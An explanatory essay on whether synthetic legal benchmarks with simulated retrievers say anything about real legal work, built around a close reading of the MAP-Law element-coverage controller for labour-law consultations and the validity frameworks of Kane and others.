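# The validity of synthetic legal benchmarks with simulated retrievers

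## What a synthetic legal benchmark is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The tasks in a synthetic legal benchmark come from invented cases, with facts written by a person or a language model, or generated from a fill-in template. Many of these benchmarks also simulate legal search. Instead of searching a full database of statutes and judgments, the system queries a small collection that the researchers prepared, or receives made-up results. Researchers have built such benchmarks for labour-law advice, criminal liability and the filing systems of large law firms. They are quick to make and easy to mark, but it is hard to know whether a system that does well on them would also do well on a real dispute.

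### Legal elements

A legal element is one condition that must hold for a claim, an offence or a defence to succeed. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer who never turns up. New Jersey Courts' *Bilateral Contracts* (1998), a model jury instruction, lists four things the homeowner must prove: the two made a contract containing certain terms, the homeowner did what it required, the roofer did not, and the roofer's failure caused a loss. If any of the four is missing, the roofer wins. For example, if another roofer did the same job the next morning at the same price, there may be no loss, and the claim would then fail under this instruction even if the breach was obvious. Defences are considered only after the homeowner has proved all four elements.

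The Massachusetts equivalent, *Overview of Elements* (2024), has nearly the same list, with a few differences that could decide a case. For example, it excuses a plaintiff from performing where the other side's conduct justifies that, and it tells jurors to treat any element on which the parties agree as already proven and to concentrate on the rest. The four lines are headings, and New Jersey judges add further instructions on disputed terms, implied terms and contracts that one side has only substantially performed, as the dispute requires. An element template is a benchmark builder's written list of the elements for one type of case, and its author has to decide how much of that further detail to keep.

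### Models, retrievers and agents

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns it learned from a very large body of text, rather than rules written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training adjusts the strength of the connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model can write fluent legal prose, but it can also cite statutes that do not exist.

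A retriever searches a collection of legal texts and returns the ones it ranks as relevant, either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software gives these texts to a language model together with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If someone asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can read it in a retrieved document instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

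Retrieval helps less in law than one might hope. The three commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. This is partly because legal relevance depends on more than wording. A passage can match the question almost word for word but come from the wrong jurisdiction or decade.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The agent takes an action, such as a search, and receives an observation, such as a list of statutes or an error message. It then updates its record of the situation and picks the next action. The loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds planning and memory to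 what a bare model lacks. The controller is the part of the agent that decides whether to search again, ask the client a question or stop. *MAP-Law* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test the controller with fifty invented labour-law consultations.

### How researchers build one

Builders of a synthetic legal benchmark begin by choosing case types. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) picked Canadian courts and tribunals that hear disputes an ordinary person might have, such as a landlord entering a flat without notice.

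Builders usually write an element template for each type next. For the roofer, it could be the four lines above. Some builders go much further. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about rules, contains 285 numbered legal rules, divided into ten separate sets and arranged in layers. Bare facts establish intermediate concepts, the concepts trigger provisions, and priority rules determine which provision prevails when two conflict.

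The builder then creates the cases, often by fixing the conclusion first and working back to the facts, whereas a lawyer starts from messy facts and reasons towards a conclusion. Wu and colleagues choose the provisions that a case should trigger and solve for facts that would trigger them. They use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to confirm that the intended answer follows. They then turn the facts into prose, leaving out the intermediate concepts so that the tested model has to work them out.

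*LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) did something similar for the legal-software company Harvey, on a much larger scale. Each matter (one piece of work for one client) starts as a specification of about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. It contains facts such as a 10% escrow or a two-year non-compete clause. Software then expands it into 10 to 200 documents. The answer key comes from the specification, which the tested agents never see. To make the roofer case fail on loss, a builder would likewise decide first that loss is missing, then write in the second roofer and the matching price.

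The system also needs something to search. Builders collect or write statutes, judgments and notes, and they may add texts that do not help. Zhao and colleagues included 588 real decisions in their collection, some purely as distractors. A test can run an ordinary retriever over such a collection, or it can use a simulated retriever, which stands in for searching the law at large and returns either items from the small prepared set or made-up results.

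All the compared systems then work through the same cases with the same texts. Some are baselines, simpler systems included to measure how much the added components of the others help.

The last part of a benchmark is the score. For a closed question, a program can compare the answer with the key. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer answers are scored by similarity to a reference text, by human assessors and, increasingly, by a second language model. Pereyra and Grupen use a language model as judge, with a checklist for each task. A benchmark with element templates can instead use element coverage, the number of elements the scoring program counts as supported divided by the number on the list. If a system finds support for the contract, the homeowner's performance and the breach, but not for loss, its coverage is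 three out of four, or 0.75, even though a New Jersey jury with the same evidence would find for the roofer.

### Why researchers invent cases

The most obvious reason to use synthetic questions is that people's questions to their lawyers are confidential. Zhao and colleagues generated their questions because they could not get real ones.

An invented case also comes with a known answer. In a real file, a reviewer often has to reconstruct the right answer, and another reviewer can dispute it. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a test for agents that may see only some of the documents, avoids this dispute by generating documents from a structure known in advance. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for groups of AI agents, one script writes both the material and the answer.

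*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) points out that the reliability of simulated data depends especially heavily on its ground-truth assumptions, meaning what the builder took to be true. A proof checker can confirm that an answer follows from the benchmark's rules, but not that those rules match the law. If the template for a dismissal claim leaves out an element, the answer key for every dismissal case will leave it out too.

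The strongest scientific argument for synthetic benchmarks is probably that researchers can change one factor at a time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) covers synthetic tests for models that predict named concepts before they reach a decision. It recommends using such tests to diagnose models rather than rank them, because researchers can trace a failure to the one thing they changed. Wu and colleagues show how this works for rules. They wrote two variants of each of 250 cases, changing a single fact each time, so that only one of the two changes altered the correct answer.

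The three model configurations tested switched their answer, or gave none, in 23% to 34% of the variants with harmless changes. They got all three versions right in only 38% to 48% of cases. Real disputes do not come in matched sets like this, so authentic records could hardly have supported the experiment.

Invented material also offers some protection against leakage from training data. A model may have read a famous judgment and the commentary on it during training, so it could answer correctly from memory. Five of the ten rule sets in *HOLogicBench* are fictional for this reason.

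*SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, warns that newly generated documents give weaker protection against training on the test than they seem to. Earlier work had shown that a model can train on a reworded copy of a test without being caught by the usual check, which looks for overlapping strings of words. According to *SHELF*, the protection comes from timing, because a model cannot have trained on a document that did not yet exist. This holds only for models that predate the release, so later models need new cases.

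Human-written answers also cost money. Zhao and colleagues paid law students and a paralegal 20 Canadian dollars an hour to write answers, and a batch of eight questions took two to three hours. That is 5 to 7.50 dollars a question, which is very cheap for legal work, but the total still rises with every question. A script that derives the answer from a specification can add another case for little more than the cost of generating the text.

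Runs on a synthetic benchmark are also repeatable. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for agents that monitor websites, uses invented sites because researchers can pause them and replay the same events exactly, which no live site allows. Legal databases also change, though more slowly. Courts publish new judgments and legislatures amend statutes, so a search repeated next year may return different law.

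### From fully invented to nearly authentic

Few benchmarks are invented all the way through, and a test can have real texts and made-up questions, or the reverse.

*HOLogicBench* is mostly invented. All 1,379 of its cases are derived from formal logic, though five of its legal rule sets are simplified from Chinese criminal law and its finance questions use a real reimbursement policy from Fudan University. Harvey's imaginary firm, Calderwood & Harkness, has 266 matters, 9,288 files and 250 tasks. The clients and documents are fictional, but they are organized like those of a working firm. The two models that Pereyra and Grupen tested on these tasks met only about half of the grading criteria, mainly because they stopped searching too soon.

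*CanLegalRAGBench* is partly synthetic. A language model generated each question from a real Canadian decision that could answer it, using the voice of an invented user. Human annotators supplied the answers to the 532 questions in the final set.

J1-Eval places simulated people in mostly real disputes. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Ready Jurist One*, had language models play clients, litigants and other participants in 508 scenarios. They took the parties, claims and facts for the drafting and courtroom scenarios from Chinese court judgments, and used articles by legal experts for the consultations. The tested agent has to draw the facts out in conversation, and the researchers may have set the client's personality in advance.

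*LegalAgentBench* is even closer to authentic material. It gives agents 37 tools for working with 17 collections of real Chinese data, including 55,347 articles of legislation and 24,372 records of cases involving listed companies. Its 300 tasks, however, are constructed. Li and colleagues chained tools together into solution paths, had GPT-4 reword the resulting questions to sound natural, and ran the chains to extract the answers, which people then checked.

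A few benchmarks contain genuine questions. Zhao and colleagues list BSARD, a Belgian benchmark with 1,108 questions of a kind that people commonly put to a nonprofit legal service, and EQUALS, a Chinese one that draws on online forums. But these are single questions, whereas an authentic case record contains everything a real dispute leaves behind, from the client's first messages through the evidence and pleadings to the judgment. A forum question corresponds at most to the start of such a record.

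## One benchmark in detail: MAP-Law

MAP-Law is close to the fully invented end of this range. Cheng and colleagues made up all fifty consultations, and their agent searches a simulated collection of Chinese statutes and cases. MAP-Law is strictly the name of the controller they propose, and they call the fifty consultations a pilot.

The May 2026 paper starts from how lawyers give advice. Suppose a client complains that an employer has not paid them for overtime. The lawyer works out what the claim requires, asks for any missing information, looks up the law and only then answers. Many legal agents instead run a single search, or the same number of searches for every client. On an easy question most of those searches add nothing, and on a hard one the agent may answer before finding anything on the element that decides the case.

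Cheng and colleagues ask whether an agent does better if it tracks which legal elements already have support and uses this to decide when to search, ask the client or stop. They also ask which part of the controller produces any improvement, and whether the best version collects more material or just chooses it better.

### The map

The agent keeps a record of the consultation, which the paper calls a map and writes as

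$$G_t = (F_t, E, R_t, A_t).$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of facts the client has given by round $t$, $E$ is the set of legal elements for this type of case, $R_t$ is the legal material retrieved so far, and $A_t$ is the set of links from facts and material to elements. $E$ has no subscript because the list of elements is fixed from the start, while the other three sets grow during the consultation.

The software represents the map as a graph, a set of linked nodes. An issue node holds the legal question, such as whether a dismissal was lawful, and element nodes hold the conditions relevant to it. Retrieval-goal nodes record what evidence an element still lacks. Evidence nodes store statutes, cases, facts from the client's messages and short policy notes. Each element also has a status (unsupported, partially supported or fully supported) and a brief description of what is missing.

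In each round, the controller picks an element that lacks full support and chooses one of four actions: search the statutes, search past cases, ask the client for clarification, or write the conclusion. In the main version, a language model chooses the action and rewrites the search query to fit the dialogue and the current map. In the rule-based version, a fixed program chooses the action and builds the query from the element's name and the description of what is missing. Both versions target the unresolved elements instead of searching with the whole conversation.

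The software then compares the search results with the elements and adds a link wherever the match is strong enough. The matching is simple and relies on overlapping characters and shared legal terms. One text can support several elements.

This process leaves a log, so a reviewer can see which elements were open in each round, what the agent searched for, what it found and which condition ended the search. Cheng and colleagues consider this a large part of the design's appeal for legal work, because a person can reconstruct the decision to stop without guessing what happened inside a language model.

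### Coverage, validity and gain

The controller calculates three numbers from the map. The main one is element coverage:

$$EC_t = \frac{|C_t|}{|E|}$$

Here $|C_t|$ is the number of elements covered by round $t$, and $|E|$ is the total number on the list, as in the roofer's case. The program counts an element as covered when the client's facts and the retrieved material together satisfy that element's criterion. Every element has the same weight.

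Evidence validity coverage (EVC) is the share of the selected evidence that matches at least one element. If the agent collects ten snippets and the program links seven of them to elements on the list, EVC is 0.70. The measure is narrower than its name suggests, because a snippet that matches an element counts as valid even if the statute is no longer in force or a court would not follow the case.

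Marginal gain (MG) estimates how useful the latest search was. It is the average overlap between the texts found in that round and the elements still unresolved. If the only open question is whether a dismissal was lawful, and the search returns three provisions on social insurance, the gain should be close to zero.

### When the agent stops

The stopping rule combines the three numbers. With the thresholds that Cheng and colleagues used, the agent stops if

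$$(EC_t \ge 0.85 \land EVC_t \ge 0.70) \lor (MG_{t-1} < 0.05 \land MG_t < 0.05).$$

The left half tests for sufficiency. At least 85% of the elements must have support, and at least 70% of the evidence must match an element. The right half tests for diminishing returns and ends the search after two consecutive rounds with gains below 0.05. If neither condition is met, the agent stops after seven rounds.

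Because the lists are short, the 0.85 threshold can require the agent to cover every element. With four elements, for example, covering three gives only 0.75. The agent needs full coverage on any list of up to six elements, since five out of six is only 0.83. With seven, it can miss one and still pass. The diminishing-returns test has no minimum coverage, so two poor searches in a row end the consultation even if coverage is still zero.

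The full loop goes as follows:

1. The software sets up the issue, the elements and the retrieval goals.
2. It calculates coverage, validity and the recent gains, and stops if the rule above says so.
3. Otherwise the controller picks an element and an action. If the action is to write the conclusion, the loop ends there.
4. If not, the agent searches or asks the client, and the software links any new material to the elements and updates their status.
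5. The round counter goes up by one, and the loop returns to step 2 unless the budget has run out.
6. The agent writes its answer from whatever the map contains at the end.

Step 3 lets the controller conclude at any point, regardless of the thresholds. In one of the comparisons below, the researchers removed the threshold check but left the controller free to conclude this way.

### One consultation, round by round

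An earlier version of the paper follows one consultation from start to finish. The client has worked at a technology company for two years on a contract with a fixed salary of 20,000 yuan a month. The company has treated overtime as part of that salary and never paid extra for it. The client wants to know whether the company can be made to pay for the overtime.

The map starts with four elements: whether there is an employment relationship, whether the overtime can be established, whether the salary could lawfully include overtime pay, and whether the employer's conduct was unlawful. None of them has support yet, so coverage is zero.

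In the first round the controller picks the overtime element. The search returns Article 44 of the Labor Contract Law and some judicial interpretations. The software links them to that element, and coverage rises to 0.25.

In the second round, the agent searches for material on the salary arrangement and on how to calculate overtime pay. It finds legal texts and local guiding cases that support two more elements, which raises coverage to 0.75. Only unlawfulness is left, so the two elements must be the salary arrangement and the employment relationship, even though the search was about pay.

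The third search is for cases on unlawfulness. It succeeds, coverage reaches 1.00, and the agent writes an answer that cites four authorities.

The current thresholds fit this account, since a score of 0.75 after the second round is below 0.85 and the agent has to continue. But the earlier version used a coverage threshold of 0.60, under which the agent should probably have stopped after two rounds, with the question of unlawfulness still open.

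The statute found in the first round is also the wrong one, at least as the paper cites it. Article 44 in China Justice Observer's bilingual text, *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012), lists the events that end a labour contract, such as the expiry of its term or the employer's bankruptcy. The overtime rates are in Article 44 of an older statute, which the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) hosts in English translation as *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994). That article requires at least 150% of normal wages for extended hours, 200% for work on days off when the employer cannot give other time off instead, and 300% for work on statutory holidays.

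Two articles of the Labor Contract Law do seem relevant to this client. Article 31 requires employers to pay for overtime under the relevant state regulations, and Article 26 makes a contract wholly or partly invalid where the employer disclaims its statutory responsibility or denies the worker's rights. A lawyer would probably consider both before advising on the fixed salary. The paper may have misnamed the statute, since both laws have an Article 44.

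### The cases and the systems

The fifty cases in the current version cover seven types of dispute: wage arrears, work injury, wrongful dismissal, social insurance, breach of contract, non-compete clauses and year-end bonuses. The paper lists eight element templates, so one has no cases. The selection is deliberately weighted towards common disputes. Each case consists of a short query from the client, a case type and the legal elements the consultation should cover.

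Every system starts with the same template for a given case type, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system can work out which elements a claim requires. Cheng and colleagues chose this design to learn which controller finds the evidence most efficiently once the elements are settled. They argue that a good controller would already be useful in a product where another component supplies a checked list of elements.

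All systems also search the same simulated corpus. A statute search returns up to three items and a case search up to two. Any difference in the scores should therefore come from how each system uses its searches.

The paper compares seven systems. In the proposed system, the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro chooses the actions. The second system has the same map but chooses by fixed rules. The third and fourth are versions of the rule-based system, one without the threshold check and the other without the map. The last three are baselines that retrieve for exactly three, five or seven rounds, regardless of the case. In these runs, all the systems except the DeepSeek one are deterministic and don't call a language model.

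### The main results

The model-driven controller covered every element in every case, and it needed fewer searches than the rule-based one.

| System | Element coverage | Average rounds | Average snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, with DeepSeek V4-Pro choosing actions | 1.000 | 3.36 | 7.08 |
| Map, with fixed rules choosing actions | 0.780 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| Fixed rules, without the threshold check | 0.780 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
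| Three fixed rounds | 0.000 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Five fixed rounds | 0.000 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Seven fixed rounds | 0.000 | 7.0 | 18.0 |

Its EVC was also 1.000, which means every snippet it selected matched at least one element. It used about half as many rounds as the seven-round baseline and 61% fewer snippets. The system without a map scored zero on coverage, like the fixed-round baselines.

The systems without a map score zero on coverage because coverage is based on the support status that the controller keeps for each element, and these systems keep no such status. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these systems may still have retrieved relevant texts, and they recommend that a stronger evaluation match the texts they retrieved to the elements afterwards.

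The snippet counts for the fixed baselines are exactly what alternating statute and case searches would produce if each returned the maximum, so the collection apparently always had enough snippets to return. Three rounds give 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 snippets, five give 13 and seven give 18.

Removing the threshold check did not change the rule-based controller's coverage, rounds or snippets. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the controller's problem is its choice of actions, and that letting it search for longer would not help.

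The rule-based controller's score of 0.780 is its average coverage over fifty cases. Its coverage was zero in eleven of them, so it must have covered essentially every element in the other thirty-nine to reach that average. Cheng and colleagues also break the results down by case type, and they describe the types on which the rules fail as the hard categories.

### The eleven hard cases

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran those eleven cases with a maximum of one, two, three, five and seven rounds to see whether allowing more rounds would help. For the model-driven side they used Qwen-Plus, another Chinese language model, because it had matched the main coverage result and responded faster than the other alternatives.

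The rule-based controller scored 0.000 at every budget. Qwen-Plus scored 0.545 with one round and 1.000, the maximum, with two. Fully covering six out of eleven cases would give a score of 0.545.

In another variant, the researchers barred Qwen-Plus from writing its conclusion until the budget had run out. With a limit of five rounds, it used an average of 5,006 tokens per case and took an average of 29.7 seconds to respond. With a limit of seven, it averaged 55.7 seconds and 8,461 tokens, compared with about 2,200 tokens when it could stop by itself.

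The paper interprets this to mean that stopping saves money and time only once the controller chooses actions well enough to solve the case. A good stopping rule would not have helped the rule-based controller on these eleven cases, because the controller had not found support for a single element by round seven.

### Other models and new sets of cases

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on DeepSeek, and it does not seem to, at least on these cases. The four language models they tried did equally well on coverage and took the same number of rounds on average. They differed mainly in token use and response time. Repeating the DeepSeek run with the same settings again gave full coverage.

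The MAP-Law paper concludes that the structure around the model matters more than the choice of model, as long as the model can pick sensible actions. The model receives a list of elements showing which are open and chooses from a short menu of actions, so it does not have to handle the consultation from the raw dialogue.

The last experiment used four new sets of thirty cases, each generated from a different seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The rule-based controller's coverage ranged from 0.533 to 0.733 across these sets, below the 0.780 it scored on the original fifty cases. The lowest and highest scores correspond to sixteen and twenty-two fully covered cases out of thirty, so coverage may again be all-or-nothing in each case. Cheng and colleagues consider the new sets a stronger check than repeating the DeepSeek run because they change the mixture of case types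 as well as the individual cases.

### What changed from the earlier version

The earlier version of the paper has the same basic idea but uses different settings, reports different results and describes the data differently. Anyone who quotes a number from MAP-Law should check which version it comes from.

In that version, the DeepSeek controller reached a coverage of 0.860 with 2.9 rounds and 5.8 snippets, while the rule-based controller reached 0.520 with 3.0 rounds. The researchers tuned the thresholds on ten separate cases, setting them at 0.60 for coverage, 0.80 for evidence and 0.03 for gain. That version also defined EVC differently, as the share of retrieved evidence that the final answer cited.

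The rule-based score rose from 0.520 to 0.780 after Cheng and colleagues fixed the code that estimates marginal gain for Chinese text. The faulty estimates had probably made the controller stop too early, since the fix also raised its average number of rounds from 3.0 to 4.7.

The interpretation of the stopping rule also changed. The earlier version compared the DeepSeek controller's 0.860 with 0.780 for a variant without stopping, and suggested that too much retrieval adds noise and lowers coverage. In the current version, the variant without the threshold check is a rule-based program that scores the same as the ordinary rule-based controller, and the paper describes stopping as a way to control cost.

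The two accounts of the data are harder to reconcile. The earlier version describes fifty cases in eight areas of labour law, each with a reference answer and a set of supporting statutes and judgments. Three people with legal training identified the elements and chose the supporting material, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). That version also describes a working retriever, which used a Chinese language model to compare meanings and returned the five closest texts. The current version describes synthetic cases and a simulated corpus.

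Yet some results are identical in both versions. The seven-round baseline collected 18.0 snippets in each, and the variant without the stopping rule has the same coverage, number of rounds and number of snippets. A retriever that returned five texts each round would have produced 35 over seven rounds, unless the program discarded many as duplicates. The simulated corpus may therefore have produced the earlier figures too.

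### What the authors claim

Cheng and colleagues describe coverage as an internal measure of how the controller manages retrieval when the cases are synthetic and the elements are given in advance. They write that the scores "should not be interpreted as deployment-level legal correctness". A system with full coverage could still give a client bad advice, and the experiment was not designed to test for this.

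MAP-Law claims that legal-element coverage is a useful signal for deciding when to retrieve and when to stop. It also recommends its general design, in which an agent monitors whether the required elements have support instead of just collecting relevant text.

The earlier version discusses the limitations at more length, and most of them apply to the current experiment too. It calls the study a proof of concept because fifty home-made cases in one area of law cannot show that the method would work in other areas. It also says that coverage depends on how finely someone has divided the claim into elements. If the elements are too broad, the agent may appear to have finished when it has not. It may also keep searching unnecessarily if they are too narrow.

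The thresholds have no basis in legal theory either. For the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues tuned them on ten cases kept apart from the test. They admit this is unsatisfactory from a legal point of view, since different types of case may need different standards of completeness. They suggest that future versions might set the thresholds by risk, so that a first client conversation would need less support than trial preparation.

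The map also shows only that a statute was linked to an element, not why the statute was enough. The authors did not measure whether the agent invents law or cites it wrongly. They think anyone planning to use such a system would need to test whether its citations are accurate and whether it corrects a client's false assumptions about the facts or the law.

MAP-Law reports two failures from the earlier experiments. In a dispute over a non-compete clause with seven elements, some of which depended on others, the agent used all seven rounds without reaching the coverage threshold. In another case, the texts the agent found were on the right topic but too abstract to link strongly to the facts, so one element never received more than partial support.

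Cheng and colleagues want future work to use larger and more realistic consultations, with longer conversations and clients who omit or misstate facts and change their goals partway through. They also suggest that a deployed system should decline to answer, or call in a person, whenever an important element still lacks support.

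## Stating what a score is meant to show

The best MAP-Law controller scored 1.000 on element coverage. A researcher could take that to mean the controller found support for every element on its list, while a law firm could take it to mean the product is ready for clients. Cheng and colleagues rule out the law firm's reading, but several readings lie between the two, and each needs different evidence. Writing down the claim first, including the setting it applies to, therefore makes the result easier to judge.

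Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of systems $F$, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of extra assumptions needed to draw it from the scores. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions, looking for evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In practice, researchers often start with a claim that is too broad and have to repeat these steps.

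### Construct validity and its kinds

A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as skill at legal research. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things like personality.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the main American standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity in terms of how people interpret a score for a proposed use. A benchmark is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, the fifty MAP-Law cases could be good evidence about when a controller stops searching but poor evidence about the quality of its advice.

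Content validity concerns whether the tasks represent all the important parts of the construct. Suppose a benchmark on dismissal claims never includes a client who has waited too long to file. A system could get a perfect score without ever checking a deadline, so the benchmark would have poor content validity as a test of dismissal advice.

Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real setting. A benchmark might give the system one paragraph of facts, whereas a real client might send forty screenshots and forget to mention the date of the dismissal. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts later performance. A firm could check this by scoring three research tools on a benchmark, using all three for a year, and comparing the scores with how often its lawyers had to correct each tool.

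Convergent validity means that the results of tests of the same ability agree. If two benchmarks both measure how well systems find statutes, a system that beats its rivals on one should usually beat them on the other. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives an example outside law in which results disagree. Large language models have more or less solved a family of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, yet they were less accurate than specialized systems on some types of pronoun from real text.

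A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't correlate strongly with scores on tests of different abilities. If scores on the statute benchmark correlate with scores on a geography quiz as strongly as they do with scores on other tests of legal research, the benchmark may just be measuring a model's general capability. Formatting can cause a similar problem. The language models in MAP-Law have to return each decision in JSON, a machine-readable format, with four fields. A model that got the format wrong could lose coverage for a reason unrelated to law, although none of the four models in the experiment seems to have had this trouble.

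### From a performance to a decision

Nobody can tell from this list of kinds which evidence to look for first. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test doctors and nurses with simulations, Cook and Hatala (2016) find the same fault with a later list of five sources of evidence. They credit the testing specialist Michael Kane with an approach that addresses this fault.

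Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument with four inferences, leading from what the test-taker did to what someone decides to do about it.

A score has to capture what was good or bad about a performance. Evidence that it does includes how the scoring rules were written, how the raters were trained and whether independent raters agree. If a program does the scoring, a lawyer could mark a sample of the same answers by hand and compare the results.

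Generalization is the inference from a test score to performance on similar tasks. Kane calls these tasks the universe of generalization, which *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains as the tasks that the test might reasonably have included. Evidence for this inference includes a sensible sampling plan, enough tasks, and consistent results across them. For AI systems, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the system is independent of the test data, the cases are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough cases.

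Extrapolation is the inference from performance on a test to performance in practice. Cook and Hatala point out that people usually want to know how someone would perform in real life, not in a simulator. A realistic setting is some evidence for this inference, as are higher scores for experts than for novices, but a correlation with real results is much more convincing. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* cites research in which scores on high-stakes medical case exams correlated with rates of complaints to regulators. The legal equivalent would be to compare a system's benchmark score with the number of errors that lawyers later find in its work on real files.

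The last inference goes from performance to a decision, and it needs evidence about consequences. Cook and Hatala's example is the prostate-specific antigen test. High antigen levels are strongly associated with cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. Similarly, a legal tool might find the right law more often than a trainee does and still leave clients worse off if the firm stopped checking its work.

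Some scholars think the decision does not belong under validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. The dispute is partly about terminology, since a firm buying a legal tool needs both kinds of support whatever they are called.

Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge because the failure of one can be enough to invalidate the conclusion, so strong evidence for the scoring can't make up for missing evidence about practice. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* applies this approach to a test of setting up a surgical robot. A yes-or-no checklist supports the scoring, and agreement between independent assessors supports the generalization. Using a working robot partially supports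 the extrapolation. The evidence for decisions is the least developed, so the test can help trainees improve but cannot yet justify accrediting them.

Researchers have started to use the approach for AI too. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses it to find the gaps in the case for SQuAD, a benchmark made of questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

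### Five claims about one controller

Someone who reads the MAP-Law results could have any of these claims in mind, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The controller covers the listed elements in the simulated setting.
2. It does this better than the alternatives tested there.
3. It would do this on other generated cases.
4. It would do this on authentic case records with real legal search.
5. Using it leads to correct legal advice.

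Taken literally, the claim about covering the listed elements needs almost no inference, because the program counted every element in every case as supported and logged how it did so. But if "covers" means that a lawyer would agree each element has support, the claim needs evidence about the scoring, which the experiment does not provide. Cheng and colleagues warn that their simple text matching may give too much or too little credit in realistic legal texts.

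The comparison with the rule-based controller is good evidence for the claim that the system beats the alternatives, because the controller had the same map, cases and scoring program. The controller fell short only in eight social-insurance cases and three non-compete cases, where it covered nothing. The comparison with the fixed-round baselines is very little evidence for the claim, since their zeros result only from lacking the map.

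Synthetic benchmarks make it easier to test whether the result generalizes to other generated cases, because the builder can always produce more. Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen-Plus on the four new sets of thirty cases. It covered every element in all of them, and its average number of rounds stayed between 2.97 and 3.30. They did not report running DeepSeek, the model behind the main result, on these sets.

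This is decent evidence, but the cases within a type may hardly differ. On the set where the rule-based controller did worst, its coverage was 0.533 and it averaged 5.4 rounds. Sixteen fully covered cases at four rounds each and fourteen complete failures at seven rounds each would give exactly those figures. The same arithmetic reproduces its averages on the other three sets. In the original fifty cases, it averaged four rounds on every type it could handle and seven on the two it could not. The new sets therefore seem to differ from the original mainly in their proportions of easy and hard types.

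More cases from the same generator would not close the gap with practice. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are generated cases and $Q$ is the distribution that the generator draws from, the average score estimates an expected value under $Q$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} EC(c_i) \approx \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}[EC(c)]$$

A law firm wants to know the expected value under $P$, the distribution of its actual clients. A larger $n$ improves the estimate for $Q$, but it doesn't show how far $Q$ is from $P$. So a synthetic test can support the first three claims without any real cases, as long as a lawyer has checked the scoring and the third claim is limited to cases from a similar generator.

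The claim about authentic records and real search is an extrapolation, and MAP-Law provides no direct evidence for it. Cheng and colleagues say that their results on the new sets do not establish real-world robustness. Getting that evidence would require running the same controllers on real files with a real legal database. It would be best to change the files and the search separately as well as together, since otherwise nobody would know which caused a drop in the score.

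A weaker version of this claim, that the model-driven controller beats the rule-based one, might hold on authentic records even if its coverage there were well below 1.000. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into categories. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by imitating the original procedure, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. This analogy is only a reason to run the experiment, because the rebuilt ImageNet still consisted of real photographs, collected in much the same way as the old ones. Moving from an invented consultation to a client's file is probably a much larger change.

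The claim about correct advice needs still more evidence. Lawyers would have to judge the final answers, because an agent can have a supporting text for every element and still apply the law wrongly. The word "using" also makes this a claim about cause and effect, so researchers would need to compare the advice people receive with and without the controller, including cases where a busy lawyer accepts a wrong answer. A firm deciding whether to adopt the system should also ask whether it works equally well for different groups of clients, since Freiesleben and Zezulka include fairness across groups among their conditions for decisions.

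### What benchmark builders usually report

MAP-Law is not unusual in leaving the stronger claims untested. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025; not the 2026 paper of the same title) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search and a first pass by a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

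Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks. The share that compared their results with a more realistic setting was 31.2%, and the share that included items written by language models was also 31.2%.

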